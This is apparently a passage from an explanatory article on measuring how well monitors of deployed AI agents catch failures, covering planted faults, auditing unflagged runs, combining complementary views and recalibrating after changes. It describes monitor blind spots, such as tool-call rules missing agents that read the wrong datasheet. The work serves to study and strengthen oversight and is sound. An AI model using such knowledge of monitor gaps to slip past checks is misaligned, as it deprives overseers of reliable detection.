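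Ye and Lin wrote two rules based only on which tools an agent called. One flags a run in which the agent never opened or navigated the datasheet. The other flags a run in which it navigated the datasheet but used neither the text search nor the table reader. To test the rules, they planted 50 faults by withholding exactly these tools and supplying the right value. The rules caught all 50, but this was guaranteed because each planted fault was the condition that a rule checks.

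In another 100 runs, the agents could call every tool, but the tools returned either nothing or the contents of a different datasheet. Agents answered in eight of these runs, and all eight answers were wrong. In six, the agent accurately reported information from the wrong datasheet. The rules cannot detect such failures, because the agent called all the expected tools.

An operator can reduce this problem by asking someone who has not seen the rules to write the faults. The detection rate of Panthi and Abdelfattah's contracts fell from about 80% to 46% on faults written this way. Operators can also test the monitor on past incidents, but only if nobody used them to design it. Planted faults still do not show how common each kind of failure is in real use, so a monitor that catches 80% of them may catch a much smaller share of real failures.

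Planted faults solve the sample-size problem. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 confirmed positive cases are enough to estimate a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If 2% of runs fail, someone would have to label about 5,000 random runs to find 100 failures.

### Checking runs that raised no alarm

To find out how many real failures a monitor misses, somebody has to label a random sample of the runs that it did not flag. If a share q of those runs failed, the probability that n random runs contain no failure is:

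(1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 contains no failures, the failure rate among unflagged runs is below about 1%. In the example at the start, with 8,920 unflagged runs, the monitor could still have missed up to about 89 failures. If reviewers have checked all the flagged runs and confirmed 100 failures, the monitor's recall is at least 100/189, or about 53%.

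In that example, the monitor missed 100 failures, so a sample of 300 would contain three or four on average. Finding three would put the failure rate among unflagged runs between about 0.2% and 3%, and recall between roughly 30% and 85%. A small audit can therefore show that a monitor misses failures, but not precisely how many.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Ye and Lin's rules raised no false alarms on 207 good runs, which would put the false-alarm rate below 1.4% if the runs were independent. But the runs came from only 74 combinations of question and model. Counting these combinations instead of runs raises the limit to 4%, and counting only the 25 questions raises it to 11%. Similarly, 300 runs of the same kind of booking are little evidence of how a monitor will perform on refunds.

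The audit also fails if the reviewer shares the monitor's blind spot. The reviewer should therefore check the database, contact the customer or repeat the work from original sources, rather than read only the transcript. Mixing flagged and unflagged runs and hiding the monitor's verdicts helps keep reviewers from reading the unflagged runs less carefully.

User complaints can reveal failures that a random sample may miss. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends linking each complaint to the full record of the run, in addition to regular checks by experts. Complaints cannot measure the failure rate, because many users don't notice or report errors. But a confirmed complaint about a run that the monitor didn't flag reveals a missed failure, which the operator can add to the set of planted faults.

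### Choosing views that fail differently

The results for each planted fault also show which view to add. Suppose a monitor compares repeated runs and flags 60 of 100 planted faults. The operator tests three additional views:

| Additional view | Faults it flags alone | Faults it adds | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded runs | 65 | 6 | 66 |
| Second model reading the transcript | 50 | 12 | 72 |
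| Comparison of the agent's claim with the database | 35 | 25 | 85 |

The database comparison is the best view to add to repeated runs because it finds most of the faults they miss, even though it flags the fewest on its own. Rewording flags the most, but mainly faults that repeated runs already find. The operator should also count the false alarms each view adds. If a new view wrongly flags another 5% of the 9,800 good runs, reviewers have 490 more runs to read.

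Before any tests, the operator can list what the existing views share, including the person who wrote the rules, and look for a view that doesn't depend on the shared part most likely to be wrong. If that part is the database, a payment provider's record could reveal the mistake.

### When to recalibrate

A monitor needs new thresholds, and often new trusted runs, when the operator changes the model, its instructions, the tools or the harness. One of Dubey's monitors, for example, flagged 75% of good runs after the model changed. A change in the tasks can have a similar effect. If an airline's agent suddenly has to handle hundreds of storm cancellations, many good runs will look unusual. Naagarajan and Streif recommend calibrating separately for each deployment and rechecking the calibration periodically.

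The operator may not know when part of a deployed system has changed. During Ye and Lin's study, the service hosting one model changed its software, and the model stopped making proper tool calls when the required output format was large, though every request still returned a success code. An operator can detect such a change by running a small, fixed set of tasks every day, some with planted faults. The runs without faults show whether false alarms have become more common, and the faulty runs show whether the monitor still detects what it used to.

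An unexpected number of alarms in ordinary use is another warning sign. The monitor in the opening example should raise about 1,080 alarms per 10,000 runs. If it raises 3,000, the agent may have deteriorated or its normal behaviour may have changed. If it raises none, the monitor may have stopped working.

New trusted runs should come from audited runs, which somebody has confirmed succeeded, rather than simply from runs the monitor left unflagged. In the example, about 1% of the unflagged runs are failures that the monitor cannot detect, and using them as a reference would make the monitor treat such failures as normal. After the agent changes, the monitor can record its verdicts without acting on them, as Wu's observer did during its trial, until enough audited runs of the new version are available.
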